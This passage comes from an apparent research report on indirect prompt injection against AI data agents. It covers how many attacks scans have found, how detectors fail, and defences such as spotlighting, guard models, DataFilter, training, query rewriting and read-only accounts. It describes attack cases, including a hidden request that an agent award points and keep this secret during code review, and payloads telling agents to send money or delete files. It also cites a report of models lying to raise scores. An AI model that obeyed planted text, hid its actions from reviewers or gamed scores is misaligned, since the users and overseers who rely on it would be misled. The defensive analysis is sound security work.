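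This suggests a narrower boundary than either side draws. A supplier who falsely describes a trowel as stainless steel has entered bad data, because the field exists for suppliers to describe their goods and the lie concerns only the trowel. A supplier who uses the same field to state how the shop calculates revenue is trying to control how the agent handles other people's data, which is much closer to an injection even if it reads as a statement of fact. The boundary isn't always clear. A false claim that a trowel is the shop's best-seller is about the supplier's own product, but it also answers a question that the agent should settle from the orders table.

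The distinction matters when a company tests its defences. OpenAI notes that screening inputs for a well-developed attack is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Choi and colleagues found that the best existing defences for agents cut the success rate of planted instructions to between 0 and 0.7 per cent, but forged data still succeeded in up to 50 per cent of attempts. A company that tested its agent only with planted commands would have seen almost none of those failures.

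## Whether the attack surface is unbounded

An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can put something into a system. One reason to call a data agent's attack surface unbounded is that nobody can list every text that might mislead the agent, so a company can't test it against them all. But "unbounded" could refer to the wording of an attack, its possible writers, the places where they can put it, the delay before the agent reads it, or the volume of text to check. The table compares a chat box with a company's data on each point.

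| No limit on | Chat box | Company data |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | True | True |
| Writers | Usually one user, often logged in | Anyone whose words end up in a table or file |
| Places | One entry field | Every name, comment, free-text column and file that the agent can open |
| Delay | The model reads the message within seconds | The text can wait for years |
| Volume | One message at a time | Often hundreds of millions of cells |

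An injection can be worded in a practically unlimited number of ways, although the number is finite because every field has a maximum length. A column name of 63 characters, using only lower-case letters and spaces, allows 27⁶³ or about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Most are gibberish, but ten words chosen freely from a vocabulary of a thousand still give 10³⁰. Attackers already use this variety. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 post from Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, describes a scam advertisement with 24 hidden injection attempts on one page. The attempts used several languages and encodings, apparently so that at least one would get past a filter and persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement.

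The other four differences usually hold, but not always. A user can paste a stranger's email into a chat or upload a document, as the victim did in Zenity's demonstration, and the chat then contains a second author's words. But the user still chose what to add and when, whereas with a database the agent chooses what to read, and the user may never see it.

An agent may read injected text long after an attacker planted it. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI agents and found 43 attacks in issues and pull requests. When they checked again on 10 November 2026, 34 were still in place, including one from December 2025. If an agent saves notes, an attack can persist in them after someone deletes the original text.

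### Counting the cells

Suppose a company has 500 tables with 20 columns each. It then has 10,000 column names and up to 10,000 column comments. At ten seconds each, one person could read all 20,000 in about 56 hours. If 5 per cent of the columns hold free text and each has a million rows, there are also 500 million cells to check. At five seconds each, that would take one person hundreds of working years.

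A program can check cells much faster than a person can. Nakibly and Babo's detector for hidden text processed about 4,300 items per second on a laptop. At that speed, 500 million cells would take 32 hours. But programs also make mistakes. If the program wrongly flagged one harmless cell in a thousand, a person would have to review 500,000 false alarms, which is about 17 weeks of full-time work at five seconds each.

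Most of the suspected attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub were false alarms. They first searched one month of activity for 3,721 suspicious phrases. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by the projects' owners, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false alarms. Many of these were ordinary English, and others came from people discussing prompt injection. In the main study, two rounds of classification by language models and a check against project templates left 1,019 items labelled as attacks. Only 32 of these were real, and manual review found another 11 under a different label.

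### The argument against relying on inspection

The argument that a company can't make its agent safe by inspecting its data has four premises.

1. Any text that the agent reads can steer it.
2. The company can't list in advance everyone who might write such text.
3. The company can't predict which text the agent will read.
4. No finite filter recognises every harmful wording.

If all four are true, inspecting the data in advance can't guarantee that outsiders' text will not steer the agent.

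The claim about steering is slightly too broad, because a date or a two-letter country code has no room for an instruction. If the other 95 per cent of the columns hold only such values, their cells should not be counted. The claim is hard to deny for free text, since researchers have steered agents with job postings, support tickets, emails and tool descriptions. Some models resisted every attempt in a particular test, but this doesn't guarantee they would resist the next attempt.

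One database account often writes on behalf of many people, as a web form's account does. This weakens a reply that a company could make to the second premise, that its database has a finite catalogue and a list of the accounts that may write to each table. Nakibly and Babo found an example in a small game on the chat service Discord. The game's bot files players' feature requests as GitHub issues, which a coding agent then implements. One request contained a hidden instruction to award the requester a million points and keep this secret during code review. GitHub's records would show only the bot's account, but any player could have written the text.

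However, the company only needs to know which columns contain these outsiders' words, not the outsiders' names. An engineer who spent a minute on each of the 10,000 columns could label them all in about 167 hours. The labels would have to follow the text whenever a program copies it into another table or a model summarises it, and someone would have to label new columns. This is a lot of work, but it is finite, so the second premise, though true, is less damaging than it sounds.

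*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) points out that an attacker who plants text can't control whether or when an agent reads it. Most planted text probably never reaches a model, and a single row in a large table is unlikely to appear in a random sample. But attackers can improve their chances by writing text that matches likely questions, so a company can't rely on the agent missing it.

Since the agent chooses what to read at run time, a program can also wait until a query runs and check only the few cells it returns, just before the model sees them, rather than all 500 million. This largely removes the problem of volume, but the program must still be able to recognise an attack. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise.

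### Formal limits on detection

A filter that blocks all text would catch every harmful wording, so the fourth premise is only interesting if the filter must also let legitimate text through.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that some filters can't reliably block harmful prompts while letting harmless ones through. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which take a set amount of computation to open and have no known shortcut. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and disguises it as an ordinary prompt. A model with enough time opens the puzzle and responds to the request, but a much faster filter can't open it and has almost no way to tell the prompt from a harmless one.

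The theorem depends on several assumptions.

- The puzzles are secure, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.
- Ordinary prompts vary enough to hide a puzzle among them.
- The filter is much faster than the model. If the model takes time *t* per token, the filter's running time must grow more slowly than *t*^ε, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1.
- The model can open the puzzles. The theorem states that for any model there is another, somewhat slower one that responds to the disguised prompts almost exactly as the original responds to the plain ones. It doesn't state that existing models can do this.

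The speed assumption is more realistic for a chat box, where a user is waiting for an answer, than for a database. A company can check stored text overnight with a model as large as the agent's own, although this would be expensive for 500 million cells. The delay between an attacker planting text and the agent reading it otherwise favours the attacker, but it also gives the defender time to run these checks.

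Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument about pairs of identical situations applies more directly to company data because it doesn't require puzzles or a limit on the filter's speed. It assumes only that the filter has no information beyond the text, such as a reliable record of authorship.

*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) examines known-answer detection, in which a second model receives a task with a known answer, such as repeating a code, followed by the suspicious text. If the model fails to give the code, the program flags the text as an injection. An attacker can defeat this check by writing an injection that also leads the second model to give the code. Training the model on such attacks helps against those included in the training, but the paper describes the set of equivalent wordings as "practically unbounded". This flaw is specific to one method and doesn't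 show that all detectors must fail.

These results support a limited version of the fourth premise. A fast filter may be unable to catch some disguised commands, and no filter can determine authority from wording alone. Neither result shows how often a good filter would fail in practice.

### Why a large surface need not mean large damage

Even if all four premises are true, an open-ended attack surface is a serious problem only for a defence that has to tell good text from bad. A website's search box also accepts any text from anyone, but a parameterised query completely protects the database from SQL injection through that box without the program having to recognise malicious entries.

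Permissions limit the damage in a similar way. If an agent can read three tables but can't change anything or send anything outside the company, it can't delete records or email them to a stranger, no matter which of the 500 million cells contains the instruction.

The possible outputs may also be easier to list than the possible inputs. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a program which checked each answer for known secrets allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the study eventually failed. The paper attributes this partly to the program having only a finite set of values to look for. A company could use the same check for access tokens, but it could not list every misleading sales ranking, so an agent with very narrow permissions can still give an employee a false answer.

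A company can count the places where an injection could be stored and the amount of text they hold, though both are large. The possible wordings and writers are open-ended in practice, and an injection can take effect for as long as the company keeps the text. Inspecting the text therefore can't guarantee that it is free of injections, but the company can still know in advance the worst action its agent could take.

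### What scans of the public web found

Far more attacks are possible than anyone has found. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases typical of injections. It then used its Gemini model to classify the matches and had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, attempts to promote a business and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. Google found few attempts to steal data, and most were unsophisticated. It saw no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

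Google also reports that the malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no underlying counts, so the increase, which Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* calls sharp, could be from 50 pages to 66, for example. The archive's selection of pages also changes from month to month, so comparing two dates gives only weak evidence of a trend.

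In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani, a researcher at the security vendor Forcepoint, describes ten payloads found on live websites. One was an instruction for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another contained a command to delete files. Others look more like jokes, such as an instruction to write a poem about corn. Sewani infers "organized tooling" from wording that several sites share, but site owners could have copied it from each other. The post doesn't show that any agent obeyed the payloads.

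Unit 42 similarly writes that attackers are actively using these injections. One of its examples is a hidden instruction to delete a database, which would be a risk if a data agent could browse the web and had permission to delete databases. But Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which an attack like the one in the scam advertisement succeeded against a real review system.

The largest count with published figures comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found 12,075 injections among 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, and two other search services brought the total to 15,387. Only 13 were attempts to extract secrets or system prompts. When the researchers tested injections on 13 models that were summarising web pages, the models complied in at most 8 per cent of cases.

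Khodayari and colleagues also found that 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the injections. They identified these injections by searching for 3,963 known phrases, so the finding does not establish that real attackers use only a small part of the possible wording, or that a short list of phrases would catch most attacks. A false statement about how a shop calculates revenue, for example, would not have matched any of the phrases.

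These scans can show little about private databases. Common Crawl contains only public pages, and site operators had written roughly 81 per cent of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found there. Visitors' comments, which are most similar to a customer's entry in a web form, accounted for only 220 of the 12,075 injections.

### Attacks on GitHub and in job applications

GitHub is a better comparison, because outsiders write issues and a project's own agents often read them. Nakibly and Babo, of the security company Radware, examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. They looked for text that agents receive but GitHub's pages don't display, so their method didn't depend on particular phrases. They found 2,281 items addressed to AI agents. About two thirds were notes projects had left for their own agents, and only 43 were attacks.

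| Where | What the researchers counted | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages in Common Crawl | Injections for any purpose | About 10 |
| GitHub | Hidden text for AI agents, for any purpose | 16 |
| GitHub | Attacks in hidden text | 0.3 |
| Job applicants' résumés | Injections | About 10,000 |

The last figure comes from a study of résumé screening that Nakibly and Babo cite, which found injections in about 1 per cent of résumés. The definitions differ, but a gap this large probably reflects motive. An applicant expects software to read the résumé and benefits directly from a favourable judgement. The shop's suppliers would be in much the same position if they knew about the data agent. A shop with 5,000 product descriptions would expect no attacks at GitHub's rate and about 50 at the résumé rate.

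The attacks on GitHub were rare but often well prepared. More than half addressed a specific agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, which the attackers must have looked up in the project's files. The most common goal was to steal passwords and similar secrets. Outsiders usually can't read a private company's files, so they would have to guess more, but an employee would not.

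The true number of attacks on GitHub is probably higher than 43, because the search left out injections in visible text. In a database, attackers have less reason to hide their text, since nobody looks at most of the rows. At least six of the 43 attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use for tests, so they may be the work of researchers. The monthly counts from June to September 2026 were 15, 5, 8 and 4, which show no clear trend, and a single account filed 11 of the 15 in June.

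### Criminal tools for sale

Criminals have begun to sell tools for these attacks. *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 post by the email-security vendor Proofpoint, describes advertisements on closed forums for programs that put injections into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Prices start at about $150 a month. One program hides white text in an email, as Zenity did in its document. Another produced a PDF with an instruction to send out all spreadsheets, but Proofpoint doubts that an agent would necessarily read the part of the file that contained it.

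Proofpoint called the techniques experimental and had not seen attackers use hidden text in emails regularly or on a large scale. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) still described the evidence this way in November. The advertisements show that sellers expect a market, but they don't show that the tools work or that many people have bought them.

Proofpoint speculates that criminals have had little reason to change their methods because deceiving people still works so well. If so, the small number of known attacks is poor evidence of how well agents would resist them. The number of attacks could rise quickly once agents with access to valuable data become common enough to be worth attacking.

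## Filtering the text and training the model

To try to stop planted text from steering its agent, a company can mark, block or delete the text before the agent's model reads it, or choose a model trained to ignore such text. Each method has stopped nearly all familiar attacks in some tests, but attackers who adapt to a defence have usually got through.

### Marking outside text

The simplest defence is to make outside text look different from the developer's own. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this. In each, a program marks or changes the outside text, and the developer uses the system prompt to explain the change and tell the model never to obey instructions in that text.

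- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text.
- Datamarking replaces every space with a special character, so "for planting bulbs" becomes "for^planting^bulbs".
- Encoding rewrites the text in a scheme such as base64, which looks like gibberish but which a capable model can decode.

The Microsoft researchers tested these methods on 1,000 documents that each contained an instruction to reply with a single keyword. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a warning in the system prompt made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the attack success rate by about half. When the model summarised documents, datamarking cut the rate from about 50 per cent to 3.1 per cent, and encoding cut it to zero. But GPT-3.5 Turbo performed ordinary tasks much worse on encoded text, so the researchers recommended encoding only for stronger models such as GPT-4. They advised against delimiters because they are less effective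 and an attacker who learns the symbols can imitate them.

Google later tested a version of spotlighting that inserted a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected words. If so, the markers help more by garbling the attack than by showing the model who wrote it, and an attack that the model can still read with the markers in it would get through.

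Spotlighting also suits documents better than schemas. Datamarking doesn't change a column name such as customer_email, because the name contains no spaces. Adding a marker inside the name could lead the model to write a query that the database rejects.

Supabase used a simpler form of marking by putting warnings around query results. The warnings reduced the risk but did not remove it. The company tested them on weaker models, which are easier to mislead. It also tried classifiers that look for dangerous content, with the same result, but gives no figures for either method.

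### Blocking suspicious results

A guard model is a second model that inspects text before the main model reads it. Pedro and colleagues built one called LLM Guard for agents that query databases. It inspects each query result and stops the process if it finds a malicious pattern. They report that it detected 99.55 per cent of 1,120 malicious prompts, which means it missed five. Each check took 0.43 seconds on average.

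They don't report how often LLM Guard blocks harmless results. A guard that blocked everything would detect every attack, so the detection rate alone can't show whether a guard is usable.

A guard that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of clean cells raises 1,000 false alarms per million clean cells. The share of alarms that are real attacks depends on how many attacks the table contains. The calculations below combine this false-alarm rate with LLM Guard's detection rate. They use the attack rates that researchers found on GitHub and in résumés, and a hypothetical rate in between.

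| Attacks per million cells | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (as in GitHub's hidden text) | 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 99.6 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 (as in résumés) | 9,955 | 990 | 91% |

The same guard would be fairly reliable for a company that screens job applications, but on data with few attacks it would waste almost all of a reviewer's time.

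False alarms also interrupt ordinary work. Suppose an employee asks for a summary of 200 complaints and the guard checks each one separately. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. A garden shop might get more false alarms, because its product descriptions are full of harmless instructions such as "rinse after use". If the guard stops the whole query whenever it flags a record, a customer could also block every summary that includes their complaint by putting an obvious injection in it.

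### Deleting the instructions and keeping the rest

In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to delete only the injected sentences, so the agent can still use the rest of a record. DataFilter is a version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It receives the user's request and the outside data, then copies out the data, leaving out any instructions that aren't part of the request.

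The researchers started with about 19,000 public examples that each pair a task with harmless data, and trained the filter to return this data unchanged. They then inserted an instruction from another example at the start, at the end or at a random point in the data, and trained the filter to return the data without it. Early versions sometimes deleted the instruction and then invented an ending for the text, so the researchers added examples that break off abruptly. These taught the filter not to continue past the end of the data.

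If a tool returns data in JSON, a program takes the structure apart, runs the filter on every field name and value, and puts it back together. In the shop, DataFilter would check each column name and each supplier's description separately. The shop might want to exempt the revenue figures, since the filtering model could occasionally miscopy a number.

Wang and colleagues compared DataFilter with other defences on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 everyday tasks for agents. The agent ran on GPT-4o. The attack in the table presents its instruction as an urgent message that the agent must deal with first.

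| Defence | User tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 42.2% |
| Delimiters | 77.3% | 32.1% |
| Prompt Guard | 71.1% | 25.9% |
| DataSentinel | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| DataFilter | 79.4% | 0.2% |

DataFilter blocked nearly all the attacks and lowered the agent's ordinary performance by only two percentage points. It added about half a second per task. DataSentinel, a guard that uses known-answer detection, flagged so much harmless data that the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks.

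DataFilter looks for commands, and its training examples included no false facts, so it might well fail to remove a statement that revenue must be multiplied by 1.5.

### Training the model to rank its sources

Developers can also train the agent's own model to resist injected instructions. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a tool's output. Training on examples in which these sources conflict teaches the model to follow the higher-ranked one. The model should then ignore a supplier's instruction that conflicts with the employee's question.

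StruQ, from the same year, puts the request and the data in separate parts of the prompt, set off by reserved markers, and a program removes any copies of those markers from the data. Its developers trained models on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign pairs each of these answers with one that follows the injected instruction, and training makes the correct answer more likely. Meta SecAlign, a large open model trained this way, had an attack success rate of 2 per cent on AgentDojo in its developers' tests.

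This kind of training requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a commercial model has to rely on the developer to do it.

### How the defences fared against adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must get past. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, ten meant to prevent injections and two to prevent jailbreaks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

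In the main test on agents, a model proposed an injection, a program ran it against the defended agent, and the model used the result to make its next proposal, for up to 800 attempts per scenario. The table shows the results on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | User tasks completed | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
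|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Repeating the user's request after the data | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it. Without an added filter, Meta SecAlign failed against 96 per cent of the adaptive attacks. An attack on StruQ succeeded in every case the researchers tried.

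The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked defended agents. People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one of these, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent.

Some defences lost less effectiveness under adaptive attack than the paper by Nasr and colleagues suggests. It reports that the fixed attack succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against spotlighting, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The 1 per cent figure was for Meta SecAlign, where the success rate was only 5 per cent even without spotlighting, so most of the apparent protection came from the model. The paper also describes the spotlighting it tested as using delimiters, the version that Hines and colleagues had advised against, so the results don't show how well datamarking or encoding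 would work.

The defences generally failed, but they gave GPT-5 Mini some protection. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios without a defence, 47 per cent with spotlighting and 49 per cent with PIGuard. The researchers expect that more attempts would raise these rates but didn't test this.

These attackers had more information than the shop's supplier would. They could see the agent's response to each attempt and, when attacking a classifier, its confidence score. A supplier who changes a product description usually learns nothing about what the agent did with it. But a supplier could practice on a copy built from the same public framework and filter, and the attack often needed only 10 to 30 attempts against Gemini. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks, and most of the attacks found in scans of the public web were unsophisticated.

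### What defenders have tried since

DataFilter's developers tested it with the same automated search. The attack succeeded in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 100 per cent without a defence. Attacks that people wrote to fool the filter succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time, so testing with those alone would have made it look stronger than it was. Some of the successful automated attacks disguised the injection as a necessary step in the user's task.

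Other researchers have tried to improve the attacks used to train models. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools and a small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against three new attacks on 40 tasks, chosen because the original model had failed them. In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger collection failed 19 tasks and the other copy failed 11.

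A difference of eight tasks could be chance, but the larger collection also gave worse results in three of the four comparisons. The researchers suggest that the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the model learned little from the extra attacks. A vendor's claim to have tested an agent against thousands of attacks therefore means little without some measure of how much those attacks differ.

Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Attackers who revised their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 hard tasks. The trained Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 64.95 per cent compared with 61.86 per cent. Checking actions against the request is less suited to an attack that only changes an answer.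 For example, an agent that follows a planted rule to leave out refunded orders is still producing the sales report the employee asked for.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a larger project of the same kind. OpenAI trained a model to attack its other models through self-play, in which models compete against each other during training, and uses what it finds to make new models more robust. OpenAI says its latest models had already saturated the commonly used tests. That is a reason to replace the tests but doesn't show that the problem is solved, because Nasr and colleagues found that a low attack success rate on a fixed test can conceal a high one under adaptive attack.

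### Recent figures for commercial models

Current models resist injections much better than 2025 models did. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests whether at least one of several injection attempts succeeds. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives the results Anthropic published with Opus 5, which cover 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report more recent results from Gray Swan's own tracker, which may use different attacks.

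| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Gray Swan |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Gray Swan |

The last two come from Moonshot and Nvidia. Nvidia's is an open-weight model, which a company can run on its own computers, and such models were generally more vulnerable in the tracker's results. A company that hosts its own model to keep its data private may therefore be using one that is more likely to follow injections.

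Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) states that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. It also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's own figures of 99.99 per cent robustness against direct injection and 97.13 per cent against indirect injection. The second figure would mean about three failures in 100 against the kind of attack a supplier could attempt.

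Filters can lower the success rate of attacks further. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 in a browser succeeded 3.7 per cent of the time without extra safeguards. When Anthropic added one filter for incoming text and another for dangerous actions, no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.8 per cent.

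Few of these tests resemble a data agent's work. Anthropic lists external red teaming, a bug bounty, coding, computer use and browser use as its injection tests, but has no heading for databases or shared documents. Coding agents do read files, and some of Gray Swan's scenarios involve tools, so the results are relevant to data agents but don't measure them directly. Robustness can also vary by setting. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models in adaptive tests of coding and computer use. On a Gray Swan benchmark, it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when it operated a graphical screen.

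*FrontierBreach*, from the AI security vendor PromptArmor, uses tasks closer to work with company data, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor claims to have successfully attacked the frontier models of every provider it tested, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

### Repeated exposure

Even if each attack has a low chance of success, repeated exposures can make at least one success likely. Suppose that each planted text that reaches the model has a 1 per cent chance of working, and that exposures are independent. The chance that 100 exposures all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. At 0.2 per cent, the rate for a single attempt on Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test, the chance of at least one success would be about 18 per cent. Only planted texts count as exposures, so a company with clean data could ask its agent thousands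 of questions without an exposure.

Real exposures are often not independent. In an extreme case, 1 per cent of planted texts always work on a particular model and the rest never do. The chance of success is still 1 per cent if the agent reads one supplier's text 100 times, but again about 63 per cent if it reads a different text each time.

The same reasoning applies when the probability of success, *p*, merely varies between texts or tasks. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, a convex function of *p*, so its average is at least as high as its value at the average *p*. Repeated attempts on the same target are therefore less likely to produce a success than they would be if *p* were always at its average. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model that show a gap of this kind.

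| Attempts | Measured success | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | – |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Dependence between attempts can also increase the risk. An attacker who sees which texts fail can improve the next one, so the probability of success rises with each attempt. A text that has worked once will probably work again on the same model, so one success may lead to many wrong answers.

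### Metadata that is supposed to guide the agent

These methods generally treat instructions in outside text as unwanted, but column comments and a shared file of business definitions can contain instructions the model should follow. If the shop puts this material in the system prompt, training the model to rank sources makes it more likely to obey the material, including anything an attacker has added. If the shop marks the material as untrusted, the model may ignore the rule about refunds.

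DataFilter's developers trained one version of their filter without the user's request as input. It stopped every attack on AgentDojo but also deleted harmless instructions that the agent needed. With the request as input, the filter would probably keep "Exclude refunded orders" for a question about sales, no matter who wrote the sentence, because the wording doesn't show whether the writer had the authority to give that instruction.

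Marking could help if a program knows where each text came from. It could put one marker on engineers' comments and another on suppliers' descriptions, and the system prompt could tell the model to use the comments as column definitions but not to act on any requests in them. Hines and colleagues describe their markers as a signal of provenance, but they tested only a rule against following any instructions in marked text. It is unclear how reliably a model would follow a more specific rule.

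One advantage of filtering metadata is that there is much less of it. The company with 500 tables has about 20,000 column names and comments. A guard with a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 20 of them, which an engineer could review in a few minutes. The company could repeat the check whenever someone changes a comment. The guard would probably catch a comment that orders the agent to export customer records. But it might miss a false rule about refunds, and even if it flagged one, the engineer would have to know the shop's real rule to reject it.

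## Limiting what the agent can read, write and send

A company can also assume that planted text will sometimes steer its agent, and limit what the agent can do next. Each limit blocks a different step of an attack. David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommended putting most of the effort into these limits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, calls the harm that is still possible once they are in place the "effective blast radius".

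| Measure | Step it blocks | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only database account | Changing records, or copying secrets into a table the attacker can read | The agent leaks data in its answer or through another tool |
| Allow-list of SQL operations | The same | A permitted command has a side effect |
| Each user's own credentials | Reading data that the user has no right to see | The agent misuses anything the user can see |
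| Row-level security | Reading other people's rows | The agent reads every row through an exempt account |
| Query rewriting | Reading other people's rows | The agent reads a table the developer forgot to list |
| Preloading the user's data | Querying for more | The agent misuses the loaded data |
| Blocking links and messages | Sending data out | Data leaves through an approved address |
| Human approval | Any action the person refuses | The person approves by habit |
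| Keeping agents off production data | Reaching live records | A copy that contains real data leaks |

None of these limits keeps a false figure out of the agent's answer.

### Read-only access

Pedro and colleagues recommend that a website open two connections to its database. The chatbot uses an account that can only read, and the rest of the site uses one with full rights. If planted text makes the model write a command to change a customer's email address, the database rejects the command.

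In their later magazine article, Pedro and colleagues instead describe a program that checks each query against an allow-list and passes on only permitted operations, such as SELECT, the SQL command for reading. On its own, this is weaker than limiting the database account's rights, because a SELECT command can do more than read. In MySQL it can save its result to a file on the server, and in PostgreSQL it can call a function that changes records. The program has to recognise every such command, while a database normally checks the account's rights whatever the command looks like. (A PostgreSQL developer can make an exception by setting a function to run with its owner's rights.) Pedro and colleagues note that public vulnerability databases include cases in which attackers could get around the restrictions in supposedly read-only SQL tools.

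The account should also be able to read only what it needs. TigerData's *Best practices for AI agents*, guidance from a database vendor, recommends a separate read-only account for the agent. The vendor's tool creates this account without access to any table, and an administrator then grants access table by table, so forgetting a table causes an error rather than a leak. PostgreSQL also allows grants on single columns. To keep the agent from leaking customers' email addresses, which a sales report doesn't need, the shop could grant access to only the other columns of the orders table.

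### Rewriting a query to return one user's rows

Read-only access doesn't stop a customer's chatbot from reading other customers' data. LangShield, the set of defences that Pedro and colleagues built for LangChain, deals with this by rewriting the model's queries. Suppose the customer with user number 5 is logged in, and an injection makes the model ask for everybody's email address:

`SELECT email FROM users`

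The developer has listed the users table as sensitive and attached the condition that the user number must match the current user's. LangShield finds the table's name in the query and replaces it with a smaller query in brackets:

`SELECT email FROM (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS users_alias`

The database runs the part in brackets first, which selects a single row. The model's original request then applies only to that row and returns one address. The number 5 must come from the website's login system, because an injection could make the model supply a different number.

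LangShield can also preload data, putting the current customer's details into the prompt before the conversation starts so the model doesn't need to query for them. This works for a customer's address and recent orders but not for a question about 100,000 orders, because long prompts are slow and expensive and may exceed the model's length limit. The developer would also have to remove the chatbot's access to the underlying table, or an injection could still make the model query it.

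Pedro and colleagues added a chatbot to an online bookshop with about 212,000 books and two million reviews, and repeated their attacks with each defence in place. They planted the indirect attacks in product reviews. The table also includes LLM Guard, their filter for query results.

| Attack | Read-only account | Rewriting | Preloading | LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asks the chatbot to delete tables or change records | Stopped | – | – | – |
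| User asks for other users' data | – | Stopped | Stopped | – |
| Planted text makes the agent change a record | Stopped | – | – | Stopped |
| Planted text makes the chatbot give a false answer | – | – | – | Stopped |
| Average time added | Negligible | 1.87 ms | 0.7 ms | About 400 ms |

The tests used GPT-3.5, but the results for the read-only account and rewriting should hold for newer models, because ordinary software enforces both. The results do depend on how completely the developer has described the data. For example, a rule for the users table wouldn't protect the shop's customers, because the orders table also contains their email addresses. Pedro and colleagues leave open whether their rewriting program handles every query correctly.

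Only LLM Guard stopped the false answer, but it is also the only defence in the table that relies on a model's judgement, which leaves it open to adaptive attacks.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

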